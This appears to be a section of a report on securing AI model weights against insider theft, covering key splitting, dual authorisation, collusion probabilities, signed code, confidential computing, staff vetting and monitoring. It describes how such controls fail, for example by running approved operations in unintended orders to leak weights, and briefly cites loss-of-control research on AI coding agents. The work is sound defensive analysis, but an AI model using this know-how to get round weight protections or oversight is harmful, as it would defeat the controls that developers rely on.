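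Encryption replaces a large secret with a tiny one. The model in the earlier example takes up 1 terabyte, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, short enough to write on a slip of paper. Upload limits and door searches have some chance of stopping a thief from taking a terabyte of data, but almost no chance of stopping one from taking a key. They still help, because the thief also needs the encrypted weights. But once a thief has read the key, they are the only protection left, so it is safest if no person ever sees the key.

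Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who takes a disk but not from someone who is logged in. Servers normally decrypt files automatically for any account with permission to read them, so an engineer with that permission can copy readable weights without handling a key. An ordinary chip also has to hold the weights unencrypted while it runs the model.

### Keys that stay in hardware

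A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and decrypts data itself. Other machines can send it data to decrypt but cannot extract the key. Someone who takes over an administrator's account can therefore use the key while they have access, but cannot copy it to decrypt a stolen drive later. Every use of the key also goes through the HSM, which can log it or block it until a second person approves.

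In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to AI chips. Each chip in a weight enclave must keep its keys in a separate secure component that the host, the ordinary server the chip is plugged into, cannot reach. The manufacturer also builds a unique key into each chip so the chip can prove its identity to other machines.

For SL5, RAND proposed putting the weights themselves inside HSM-like devices that could run the model and do limited further training but would have no function for outputting the weights. No group of insiders, however large, could then get the weights out through the normal controls, and RAND considers this far more robust than its other proposals. But RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left open how many of them could share weights during training. The specification also mistakenly requires an enclosure that meets Security Level 6 of the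 US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

### Splitting a key among several people

Someone has to be able to load the key into a new HSM or restore it after a failure, and a single person with that power could also steal it. The usual solution is to split the key into shares and give each to a different person. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 42. The company draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as y = 42 + 5x, and gives each custodian one point on it. The first gets (1, 47), the second (2, 52) and the third (3, 57). Any two custodians can draw the line and see where it crosses the axis. One custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems choose the slope at random and use a kind of arithmetic that makes every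 possible key equally likely to someone with one point. To require m people instead of two, the company replaces the line with a polynomial of degree m − 1, which takes m points to determine.

Spare shares protect against accidental loss but give thieves more options. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance of losing their share in a year, a company that needs both of two shares has about a 4 per cent chance of losing the key. With three holders, any two of whom are enough, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, but three pairs of people could steal the key instead of one. RAND's SL5 rules out any separate system for recovering lost keys, which would be another route to the weights, so a company that loses the key also loses the data.

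Splitting a key into shares protects it only until custodians combine them. If they do this on a laptop, whoever controls the laptop can copy the key, so they should combine the shares inside a hardware security module (HSM).

The internet's address system, which turns names into network addresses, has relied on this kind of control since 2010. A single key, held in HSMs at two US sites, authenticates the top of the system. At least three of seven outside volunteers must take part to activate an HSM. Even so, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) states that two-person integrity and dual control "rely on successful personnel security enforcement". So splitting a key reduces how much the company has to trust each holder, but it still has to vet them.

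### Two approvals for weight operations

Control AC-3(2) in the SL5 draft requires dual authorisation, so that a sensitive command runs only if two authorised people approve it. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation choose which commands this covers, but emphasise operations involving protected models or their keys. One reason they give for the rule is that private-sector vetting is weak, which means a company may not be able to trust any one employee to act alone.

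At least one of the two approvers for weight operations has to be a custodian. The other can come from a lower tier, which makes approvals easier to get but may weaken the control more than people expect. Suppose a company has 10 custodians and 90 other approvers, and a thief has an independent 1 per cent chance of recruiting each of them. The chance of recruiting a custodian and at least one other approver is about 6 per cent. If both approvers had to be custodians, the thief would need to recruit two custodians, and the chance of that is about 0.4 per cent.

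The draft lets companies enforce the rule with either split keys or an approval workflow, but split keys are stronger. An approval workflow is software that checks for two approvals before it runs a command, so someone who can change the software can remove the check. With a split key, even the system's administrator cannot decrypt anything without a second share.

Approval systems also count accounts rather than people, so a hacker who controls two employees' laptops can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. At SL4, RAND therefore recommended a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that other staff have time to notice and object. Delays and second approvals can slow the response to an emergency, and NIST advises organisations to consider this where public safety depends on speed, but copying a whole model is rarely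 that urgent.

### The arithmetic of collusion

Dual authorisation fails if a thief recruits two people who can approve each other's requests. The table shows the chance that a thief recruits enough custodians, assuming each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being recruited. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable figure.

| Custodians | At least one recruit | At least two | At least three |
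|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 40% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 8% |

With 50 custodians, requiring two approvals cuts the risk from 40 per cent to 9 per cent. Also cutting the number of custodians to 10 lowers it to 0.4 per cent, because a thief needs two custodians, and 10 people form only 45 possible pairs, compared with 1,225 for 50 people.

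Large groups of custodians look dangerous by the same arithmetic. If a company cleared 300 researchers as custodians so that they could enter a red zone without an escort, the chance that at least two were recruits would be about 80 per cent. The company would have to limit authority over weight operations to a few of those researchers.

These figures assume that each custodian is recruited independently, which is seldom true of people who work together. An intelligence service that recruits one custodian will probably approach others. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that such a service targets the company and that, if it does, it has a 20 per cent chance of recruiting each custodian. Otherwise, nobody is recruited. The average risk per person is still 1 per cent, but with 10 custodians the chance of at least two recruits rises from 0.4 per cent to about 3 per cent. With 50 custodians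 it is about 5 per cent, nearly the same as the chance that the service targets the company. Requiring a second approval and cutting the number of custodians both help less against an attacker like this.

Friendship has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a lone recruit has a one-in-five chance of persuading a colleague to join, the risk with 10 custodians rises from 0.4 per cent to about 2 per cent. A shared grievance, such as anger at a company's leaders over a broken promise, could turn several custodians at once without a recruiter.

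The second person may also help without knowing it. According to a 2014 National Security Agency memo to Congress, a civilian colleague of Edward Snowden's entered his own password on Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the memo is right, the colleague simply trusted someone he worked with.

Approval by habit is probably the most common way for the control to fail. An approver who sees hundreds of legitimate requests may stop reading them. If approvers accept half of all requests unread, a lone insider with a plausible request needs only two attempts on average. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, described how ordinary variation in people's work can gradually make safeguards less independent, even though no single control has failed. They analysed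 a hypothetical company that uses AI agents to write code, rather than real events. A company could measure habitual approval by having trusted staff submit requests that approvers should refuse.

### How many people need access

RAND's experts disagree about whether companies have to cut access to the "low tens" of people. The collusion figures support the cut if insiders act independently, but support it much less if one capable intelligence service recruits them all.

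Part of the disagreement disappears if "access" does not always mean the ability to read the file. Most people who work with a model need it to run, and they don't need to see its weights. At SL3, the RAND report sets different limits for different kinds of access:

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out | 100 |
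| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

For the first kind, the report suggests letting each approved researcher take out up to 1 gigabyte of results a month. One dishonest researcher who used the whole allowance for theft would need 83 years to take the 1-terabyte model, or about five years to take the 62.5-gigabyte compressed version. A second recruit would only halve those times, whereas under dual authorisation a second recruit can defeat the control completely. The limit gives less protection if the thief can compress the model to 10 gigabytes, which one researcher could take out in 10 months. The report recommends assuming that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory.

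Companies can also offer researchers a fixed set of functions instead of letting them run their own code. Security staff have to check each function, because someone who could call it often enough could copy the whole model, even if each call returned only a single weight. According to the report, popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights. Researchers would have to do without those tools, rebuild them or work on the isolated network.

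The strictest controls apply to copying the whole model. Each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and the company decides in advance how many copies it will allow.

AI companies have said more in public about how access to model weights is approved than about how many people have it. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its controls. A year earlier, OpenAI had written that access to the storage holding its research models' weights required approval from several people. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also restricted which staff could know about sensitive projects and put fingerprint checks on some rooms. None of these accounts gives the number of people who can reach the weights.

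People at other companies may also have access. OpenAI said in an October 2023 statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it did not distribute unreleased weights outside OpenAI and Microsoft, so a count of everyone with access might have had to include some Microsoft staff.

Carlucci and colleagues assumed that a typical leading AI company uses some combination of controls that includes multi-party access and hardware security keys. They based the list on public material, but warned that it mixes controls companies have described with reasonable assumptions, so it isn't evidence that every company has them all.

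### Running only signed code

An insider who cannot copy the weights directly may try to run a program that does it for them. Under the SL5 draft, machines in a weight enclave run only programs on an approved list. Staff must test each program and then sign it cryptographically, using a secret key to produce a short code that other machines can check. If someone changes the program afterwards, the signature no longer matches. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding in the enclave, meaning that engineers cannot type commands there and run them immediately.

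A signature proves that someone with the signing key approved the code, but the code may still be harmful. An insider could hide a flaw in a program and get it through review, or obtain the signing key and skip review. The signing key therefore needs the same protection as the keys to the weights, including a second approver.

Operations that are harmless alone can also do harm in combination. One might legitimately move data within a chip, and another might send results out. Someone who controls the host could run approved operations in an unintended order and leak the weights bit by bit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware (its built-in software) accept only approved sequences, or joining operations into larger blocks that reviewers can check as a whole. They say it is an open question whether such methods are practical for training, fine-tuning and research into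 how models work, where code changes often.

Chip makers sign the firmware, so a company that buys their chips has to trust them to protect their signing keys. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malicious Windows software look genuine. The theft shows that a major chip maker can lose a signing key, although these were expired certificates for Windows drivers and so did not let anyone replace the firmware on AI chips.

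### Confidential computing for weights in use

Confidential computing aims to keep weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip, so that even the people who operate the server cannot read them. When the chip starts, it records which firmware and code it has loaded and signs that record with its built-in key, a process called attestation. Another machine checks the record against an approved list and, if it matches, sends the decryption key or the encrypted data. The chip then decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answers.

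A paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs distinguishes between using the technology to protect customers' data from the company that runs the model and using it to protect the weights from whoever operates the machines. The second use matters most when an AI company rents its servers, because the cloud provider's administrators could otherwise read the weights.

Confidential computing is well established for ordinary processors. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists products from AMD, Intel, IBM, Arm, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It became possible on the graphics chips that run most AI models only in 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre a company uses, according to the same post. If a company runs its best model on new chips at one site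 and on older chips without this protection at another, a thief can target the weights at the second site.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not yet ready for routine use. The RAND report set three conditions for it to protect weights: the protected part of the chip must resist physical attack, create the key for the weights and never release it, and run only signed code that security staff have checked in advance.

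Commercial chips still did not meet the first condition when Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their designs are meant to resist. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate their memory and check code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights on the AI chip. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control both functions itself. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the host processor, but companies cannot buy it in bulk.

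In October 2025, academic researchers reported using physical access to servers to break such protections on Intel and AMD processors and undermine Nvidia's. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside the scope of these products, and AMD did not plan to release a fix. That position is reasonable for customers who mainly fear hackers and trust the people in the building. But an AI company that fears its own technicians has to rely, for now, on locked racks and two-person presence to protect against someone who can open the server.

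The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection wherever weights exist unencrypted, including in the cores that do the calculations. For example, a chip might erase its secrets when it detects an attack. The draft also requires encryption on the links between chips, because a large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data. In the 2025 talk *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan listed secure links, memory protection, attestation and key management as problems that security experts still needed to work on before the technology could cover whole clusters of AI chips. Chipmakers must design these features into a chip years before they sell it, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable chips will be available in time. They recommend that AI companies press manufacturers for these features now and test a sample of each delivery to check that the protections work.

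### The people who maintain the controls

Someone has to set up the HSMs, keep the list of approvers and decide which code the chips will accept. If an administrator can add a second account under their own control to that list, dual authorisation no longer requires two people. An attacker may find it easier to recruit that administrator than two custodians.

Companies have published little about who fills these roles. Carlucci and colleagues compared leading developers' published safety frameworks with other public documents and found mentions of access controls and lists of permitted commands, but not of the people who write the rules behind them. The companies may well have such people. Reviewers usually judge one change at a time, so without someone responsible for the rules as a whole, a long series of small, reasonable exceptions could leave the weights much less protected than anyone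 intended.

The obvious remedy is to apply the same rules to the controls themselves. At SL3, RAND asks for two approvals for any change to sensitive code, with no override that lets one person make the change alone. At SL4, it adds logs that hardware prevents anyone from editing, so an administrator who changes a setting cannot erase the evidence. A company can also bar the people who edit the list of approvers from approving weight operations.

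With these measures, even an administrator needs an accomplice, but the company still has to trust the group. If five administrators each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being recruited, the chance of at least two recruits would be only 0.1 per cent. But five people who share an office, a manager and an on-call rota are unlikely to be that independent, so the chance is probably higher.

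## Screening and monitoring staff

Split keys and dual authorisation protect weights only while a thief cannot recruit enough of the people who share the authority. A company can screen people before giving them access and watch for signs of trouble afterwards. Even weak screening is useful when a theft takes two people. In the earlier example, a thief with an independent 1 per cent chance of recruiting each of 20 custodians had a 1.7 per cent chance of recruiting at least two. If screening halved the chance of recruiting each custodian, the chance of recruiting at least two would drop to about 0.45 per cent, roughly a quarter of the original figure.

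### The five sensitivity levels

Under the SL5 draft standard, a company assigns every position a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5 and reviews that level at least once a year. These levels describe individual jobs, unlike RAND's similarly named SL1 to SL5, which describe the security of a whole company. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 covers custodians. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact access for the levels in between to a separate framework document, but the draft shows how checks and duties increase across the levels.

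| Level | Screening | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form; rescreening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form; interviews with the person and their references | Also giving notice of travel; acknowledging the dual authorisation rules |
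| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4; rescreening every 13 months | Also custodian procedures; restrictions after leaving |

The company also rescreens anyone who moves to a higher level or whose behaviour sets off an alert. If a custodian became disloyal at a random moment, the next routine check would come six or seven months later, on average. That is soon enough to notice growing debts or a new business abroad, but far too late to stop someone who copies the files within days of deciding to do so.

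Rules that require staff to report foreign contacts and second jobs depend on the staff being honest. Linwei Ding did not tell Google about his job offer or his own company in China, and a reporting rule would not have made him do so. But a company can usually prove an undeclared job more easily than a theft, and the violation gives it a reason to suspend the employee's access while it investigates.

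The draft does not specify what restrictions would apply to staff after they leave. California, where several leading AI companies are based, voids most agreements that stop a former employee from joining a competitor, so restrictions there would probably have to cover confidentiality and contact with foreign governments instead. Such restrictions matter more for research ideas, which people remember after they leave, than for weights.

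### What a private company can check

Thiergart and colleagues call the disclosure form a "Private SF-86", after the questionnaire that applicants for a US security clearance fill in. The government's form is more than 100 pages long and covers past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal records. Lying on it is a crime, and investigators can compare the answers with police and intelligence files. A company can use only what a private employer can lawfully obtain, such as court records, credit reports and conversations with references. If a reference works for a foreign intelligence service, the FBI may know, but the company almost certainly won't.

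A company cannot use the government's security clearance process to screen its AI researchers. According to RAND's guide to federal vetting, an applicant needs a government agency as sponsor and official duties that require classified information. Most AI research is not classified, so it does not meet the second requirement.

The draft describes private vetting as "inherently limited" and lists whether it is adequate as an open question. Companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law. Nevo also included personnel security in a proposal for a national programme to reach SL5. A copy of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* page, hosted outside the group's website, describes two paths the group is developing. In the first, the government investigates people and decides whom to clear. This would give the strongest assurance but might require new legal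 authority. In the second, companies use the sensitivity levels on their own, preferably with some information from the government. The copy may be a working version, so its wording could change.

Government vetting would be an improvement, but Manning, Snowden, Martin and Teixeira all passed it. The completed vetting forms are also dangerous to keep. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, and US officials blamed China. An AI company that followed the draft would hold a file on each custodian's debts and relatives abroad, which is close to the first information someone recruiting an insider would want.

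### When spies decide to spy

The best evidence on what screening can catch comes from the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, which has collected public cases of espionage by Americans since the 1980s. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) analysed 150 of them in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* and concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy. Most spies decide later, as their circumstances change, so a check at hiring usually happens before there is any intention to detect.

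Of the 150, 27 per cent had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they first tried to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff cautioned that press reports leave out many such events, and that most people have some kind of upheaval in any given eight months. Eighty per cent had shown at least one behaviour or condition that clearance investigators treat as a concern, most commonly foreign ties (44 per cent) and debts (39 per cent). But Herbig and Wiskoff had no comparable figure for people with clearances who never spied, and warned that these signs cannot predict espionage by themselves.

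Screening can even push someone towards espionage. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, had fallen into debt after his marriage failed. He feared that his next routine reinvestigation would find the debts and that he would lose his job, so in 1984 he tried to sell secrets to the Soviet Union, and the FBI caught him. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, told his supervisors that he was in distress and asked them to take away his clearance. They sent him to counselling but left him in his job, which was hard to fill, and he passed secrets to East Germany for years. Both men had problems that could be detected, and a way to step back from sensitive work without losing their careers might have helped them.

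Routine checks have a poor record of catching people who are already spying. At least six of the 150 spies gained or kept a clearance while they were active. James Hall, an Army warrant officer who sold documents to the Soviet Union and East Germany, passed two reinvestigations in seven years despite a lavish lifestyle that he explained with conflicting stories. Herbig and Wiskoff argued that the government should shift some of its effort from new applicants to people who have held positions of trust for years, because they did the most damage.

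Espionage by Americans has changed since the Cold War. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) found that 60 per cent of the 67 offenders who began after 1990 had volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 per cent of the rest, and friends or family recruited the others. Money was a motive for 45 per cent of those who began in the 1980s but only 28 per cent of the post-1990 group, so a credit check would miss many of the later offenders. Divided loyalties were a motive for 22 per cent of the post-1990 group.

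These proportions may not hold for AI companies. Nearly half of the spies in the 2002 study had no education beyond high school, which is unlikely to be true of staff at an AI laboratory. The studies also cover only known spies, and recruited ones may be harder to catch. In the 2002 study, all but one of the people whom a foreign service had recruited passed information, while the authorities stopped a quarter of the whole group before they could pass any. Espionage cases also leave out people who steal for themselves or a new employer. PERSEREC later widened its research, in a report by Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019), to all publicly known cases of people deliberately removing Defense Department resources without permission.

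The CIA's *Psychology of Espionage* names three conditions for becoming a spy: a dysfunctional personality, a crisis and an easy opportunity. An employer can do little about an employee's personality but can offer some help in a crisis. How easy the opportunity is depends on the building's other security measures.

### Agents who arrive through hiring

North Korea has shown how easily people can get hired under false names. Its government sends IT workers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, where they pose as Americans or other foreigners and take remote jobs to earn money for the regime. They rely on helpers in the United States who receive the employers' laptops and keep them running, so the workers seem to be in the country. Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" from her home in Arizona. According to the US Department of Justice, the workers she helped used 68 stolen identities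 to get jobs at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, hired one of these workers in 2024. He passed its screening, which included a background check and four video interviews, by using the stolen identity of a real person with a clean record and a photograph altered with AI. The company's security monitoring detected him when he began loading malicious software onto his new laptop, and the security team cut off the machine within about 25 minutes. KnowBe4 reported that he had not reached any of its data.

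Most of these workers seem to want a salary, but some have taken data. In June 2025 US prosecutors alleged that a person abroad had used one such job to open export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The schemes are also getting easier to run. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers with little English or technical skill had used Claude to pass coding tests and then do the job. In December 2025 Amazon's security chief wrote that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from joining since April 2024.

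An employer can prevent most of this by meeting people in person and checking their documents before giving them access. Custodians would have to come to a red zone anyway, where a colleague would watch them. A recruit who uses their own name is a greater worry. Ana Montes, a US citizen, had already agreed to work for Cuban intelligence when she joined the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Identity checks would not have exposed her, and she spied for 16 years, becoming the agency's leading analyst on Cuba. Her case is closer to what RAND's experts had in mind when they gave candidate placement the top score for the most capable states.

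### Polygraph tests and the base-rate problem

Montes passed a polygraph test in 1994. The polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying changes these responses. US intelligence agencies use it widely. In 2003, a committee of the National Research Council examined whether it could identify spies among employees.

The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. At that accuracy, which the committee considered optimistic for this kind of screening, a randomly chosen spy has a 90 per cent chance of looking more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest employee. The examiner then has to decide how deceptive someone must look to fail.

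| Threshold | Spies who fail | Honest staff who fail | Spies among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | About 1 in 200 |
| High, to spare honest staff | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | About 1 in 20 |

At the low threshold, the agency has 1,606 suspects, of whom eight are spies, and two other spies pass. Raising the threshold clears nearly all of the honest staff but lets eight spies pass. Every threshold involves this trade-off. Because honest people outnumber spies by 999 to 1, even a small error rate among them produces more suspects than there are spies.

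A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If everyone who failed at the low threshold took another test of the same quality, about six spies and 256 honest people would fail both. But a person who gets nervous in the first test will probably get nervous in the second, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. Defenders of the polygraph reply that it also deters some people and leads others to confess, effects that the table does not include. The question has little practical importance for AI companies, because a 1988 federal law bans most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff. But the same arithmetic applies to credit checks, personality tests and software that looks for suspicious behaviour.

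Screening is more practical when a company has few custodians. If it applied the low threshold's error rates to 20 custodians, it would wrongly suspect about three of them. It could investigate three people properly or quietly move them to other work, but it could not do that with 1,598. A short list of custodians also makes collusion less likely.

### Ways of watching staff

Monitoring covers what people do on the job, so it can in principle catch someone who was honest when hired. In the SL5 draft, it ranges from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest levels to intensive monitoring of custodians' work on restricted systems. The company needs a team of security, human resources and legal staff, and it suspends a person's access when the risk seems serious. The team is important because different departments tend to see different clues. NIST points to evidence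 that some insiders show open resentment or fall out with colleagues well before they commit a crime, which the people who read access logs would not normally hear about.

Logs are most useful for monitoring activity that should be rare. Only a few people may copy weights, and each copy needs approval, so software can check every copy against the list of approvals and raise an alarm if one has no match. Elsewhere in the company, thousands of people open thousands of files for good reasons, so the software can only estimate what normal behaviour looks like.

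Security staff can compare badge records with login locations. If someone's badge opens a door in California while their account logs in from Beijing, someone else is using either the badge or the account. Software on laptops can also raise an alert when somebody connects a storage device. In the earlier example a drive took 17 minutes to fill, so the software prevents a theft only if it blocks the copying automatically or somebody reaches the desk within minutes of the alert.

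Colleagues notice behaviour that software doesn't detect, but they don't always report it. Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, copied far more documents than his job required, spent freely and boasted about foreign agents. His co-workers reported him, and investigators filmed him stuffing classified papers into his clothes. Carney, however, recalled that people twice walked in on him while he was photographing documents, apologised for interrupting and left. In a poll that Herbig and Wiskoff cite, respondents were evenly split between reporting a colleague's security violation at once and speaking to the colleague first.

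A report may not be enough either. A colleague of Montes voiced suspicions about her in 1996, and an investigator interviewed her, found nothing he could act on and closed the matter. His notes proved valuable only four years later, when he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and remembered her.

Sweeps, or specialist searches of rooms for hidden devices, mainly protect conversations. With monthly sweeps, as RAND suggests at SL3, a device planted at a random time stays in place for about 15 days on average unless staff find it sooner. Anthropic announced in March 2025 that it would sweep its offices for surveillance equipment. OpenAI staff found the recorder behind a television in September 2026, and the company asked its own AI models to identify it (Bonifacic, *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*, 2026). OpenAI dismissed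 the employee whom prosecutors charged, and he is accused of using chatbots in his planning (Information Age, *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*, 2026). If that is true, investigators may be able to use chatbot histories as evidence alongside access logs, at least after the fact. Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, 2026) that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

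People often take files shortly before they leave, as Ding did and as xAI alleges Xuechen Li did. When someone resigns, a company can immediately review their past few weeks of activity, and collect their devices and close their accounts the same day. If xAI's account is right, such a review could have let the company confront Li before he left.

### How accurate automated monitoring is

Few researchers studying how well software detects insider threats have had real cases to test it on. They usually use synthetic data from Carnegie Mellon University that simulates logins, emails, web visits and portable drive use at a fictional company. The malicious insiders in the data follow a handful of scripted scenarios. In one, an employee starts working late, plugs in a portable drive and uploads files to WikiLeaks.

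On this data, Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood (2020) reported that their system caught up to 85 per cent of malicious insiders while flagging 0.78 per cent of honest users. At those rates, it would flag eight or nine of the ten spies among the National Research Council's 10,000 employees, along with 78 honest people. About one in ten of those flagged would be a spy, some 20 times the proportion for the polygraph at its low threshold. The fastest detections came 14 minutes after the first malicious action. But software had generated the malicious behaviour from a script, and a careful thief would behave differently.

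Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) came closer to real conditions. They used real computer activity from about 5,500 employees at a company, but the thefts and other misconduct were staged and inserted into the data by a separate team. Their best method reached an accuracy index of 0.979, well above the 0.90 that the polygraph committee assumed. The 50 most suspicious days of individual activity over two months contained 65 times as many staged incidents as 50 chosen at random would have.

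Google has published the most relevant results. *Facade* (2024), by Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, describes a system that the company has used to detect insider threats since 2018. The system learns which documents and databases each person is likely to open, based on their history and the people they work with. The paper reports a false-alarm rate below 0.01 per cent for detecting attackers, and as low as 0.0003 per cent for single actions such as opening one sensitive file. At the lower rate, ten million staff actions a day would produce 30 false alarms, which a company of Google's size can handle.

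Google was running this system throughout the 19 months before it found Ding's first uploads. The published rates may still be right, because software that looks for unusual access may not flag an engineer who opens the documents he works with. Custodians are the hardest case because handling the weights is their job. For them, checking each copy against an approval is likely to work better than any measure of unusual access.

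### Privacy law

Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in "high-restriction states" as an open question and name three laws. A California law requires a company that orders a background report on someone's character or way of life to tell them, get their written permission and let them have a copy. Since 2023, the California Privacy Rights Act has also let employees ask what data their employer holds about them and, in some cases, have it deleted. An Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and people can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law carelessly or $5,000 if it does so deliberately.

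None of these laws forbids an insider-threat programme. They mostly require notice, consent and data collection that is proportionate to its purpose, and the draft's agreements already make staff acknowledge monitoring. Screening and monitoring would be easy to defend in court if limited to twenty well-paid custodians who volunteered for the role, but harder if extended to the whole company, and the draft asks for the disclosure form at all five levels. An insider could also use the right to see their own file to find out what the company has noticed. The Californian law has exceptions for security, but their scope will be uncertain until a court rules.

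Screening staff in offices abroad is also subject to local rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have researchers in London, where a US company cannot simply order an American credit and criminal check. The draft does not specify what would count as equivalent screening for them or for non-citizen staff in the United States.

### Foreign-born researchers

US law generally bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin. AI companies would also lose much of their talent if they did so. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, estimated that 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States.

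Those who favour closer scrutiny can cite the Cato Institute's count of 1,485 people who spied on US soil between 1990 and 2019, for states or businesses. Of these, 890 (60 per cent) were born abroad, far above the foreign-born share of the population. In PERSEREC's 2002 study, which covered only American citizens, 83 per cent of the spies were native-born, although naturalised citizens still appeared at about four times their share of the population.

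Birthplace is nonetheless a very bad test. Suppose half of the 10,000 employees were born abroad, including six of the ten spies, in line with Cato's count. Treating every foreign-born employee as a suspect would catch six spies, miss the other four and flag 4,994 honest people, which is much worse than the polygraph.

Investigations that rely on nationality have gone wrong before. The US Department of Justice began its China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it in 2022, after critics accused it of bias and several cases against academics had failed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, over his links to China and dropped the case a year later. When Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

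Questions about family abroad are easier to defend, because a foreign government can threaten relatives. Among the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied, foreign services had recruited two-fifths of those with foreign ties and only 6 per cent of those without. A company can ask everyone the same questions, whatever their passport, and use the answers partly to protect staff, for instance by agreeing in advance whom they should call if somebody approaches their parents. Employees are more likely to report an approach if they expect help than if they expect to lose access.

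### Trust and whistleblowers

Monitoring can make people behave worse. Thiel and colleagues found in the *Journal of Management* that employees under surveillance broke more rules than others, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker when employees thought their employer treated them fairly. The misconduct was petty, such as cheating on a task or taking unapproved breaks, so the study provides little direct evidence about espionage. But a company that reads everyone's messages may make some employees resentful, and resentment is one of the things that spy recruiters look for.

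The same tools can expose people who report wrongdoing. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT, with access to internal documents and staff messages, to work out who might have leaked information to journalists. A company has the right to look for someone who is giving away trade secrets, but the same software could just as easily find an engineer who had warned a regulator about a dangerous model, and engineers know that. Former OpenAI staff could once lose their shares for criticising the company, under exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024 after the terms became public.

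An insider may call himself a whistleblower, as Snowden did, but nobody needs a copy of the weights to report a safety problem. Logging each use of the weights and searching bags for drives therefore hardly affects someone who wants to describe a risk to the authorities. Reading private messages and tracing journalists' sources would affect that person, and would add little protection for a terabyte file.

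The law protects some of these reports. A federal statute shields people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, which are anonymous only if the insider-threat team cannot look up who made them.

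## What outsiders can and cannot verify

AI companies publish a fair amount about how they protect model weights, but nearly all of it is self-reported. An outside inspector could measure an upload limit by testing the connection, but no comparable test exists for whether a custodian is honest or whether the guards would find a drive. The companies also promise the least about these risks.

### What the companies claim about insiders

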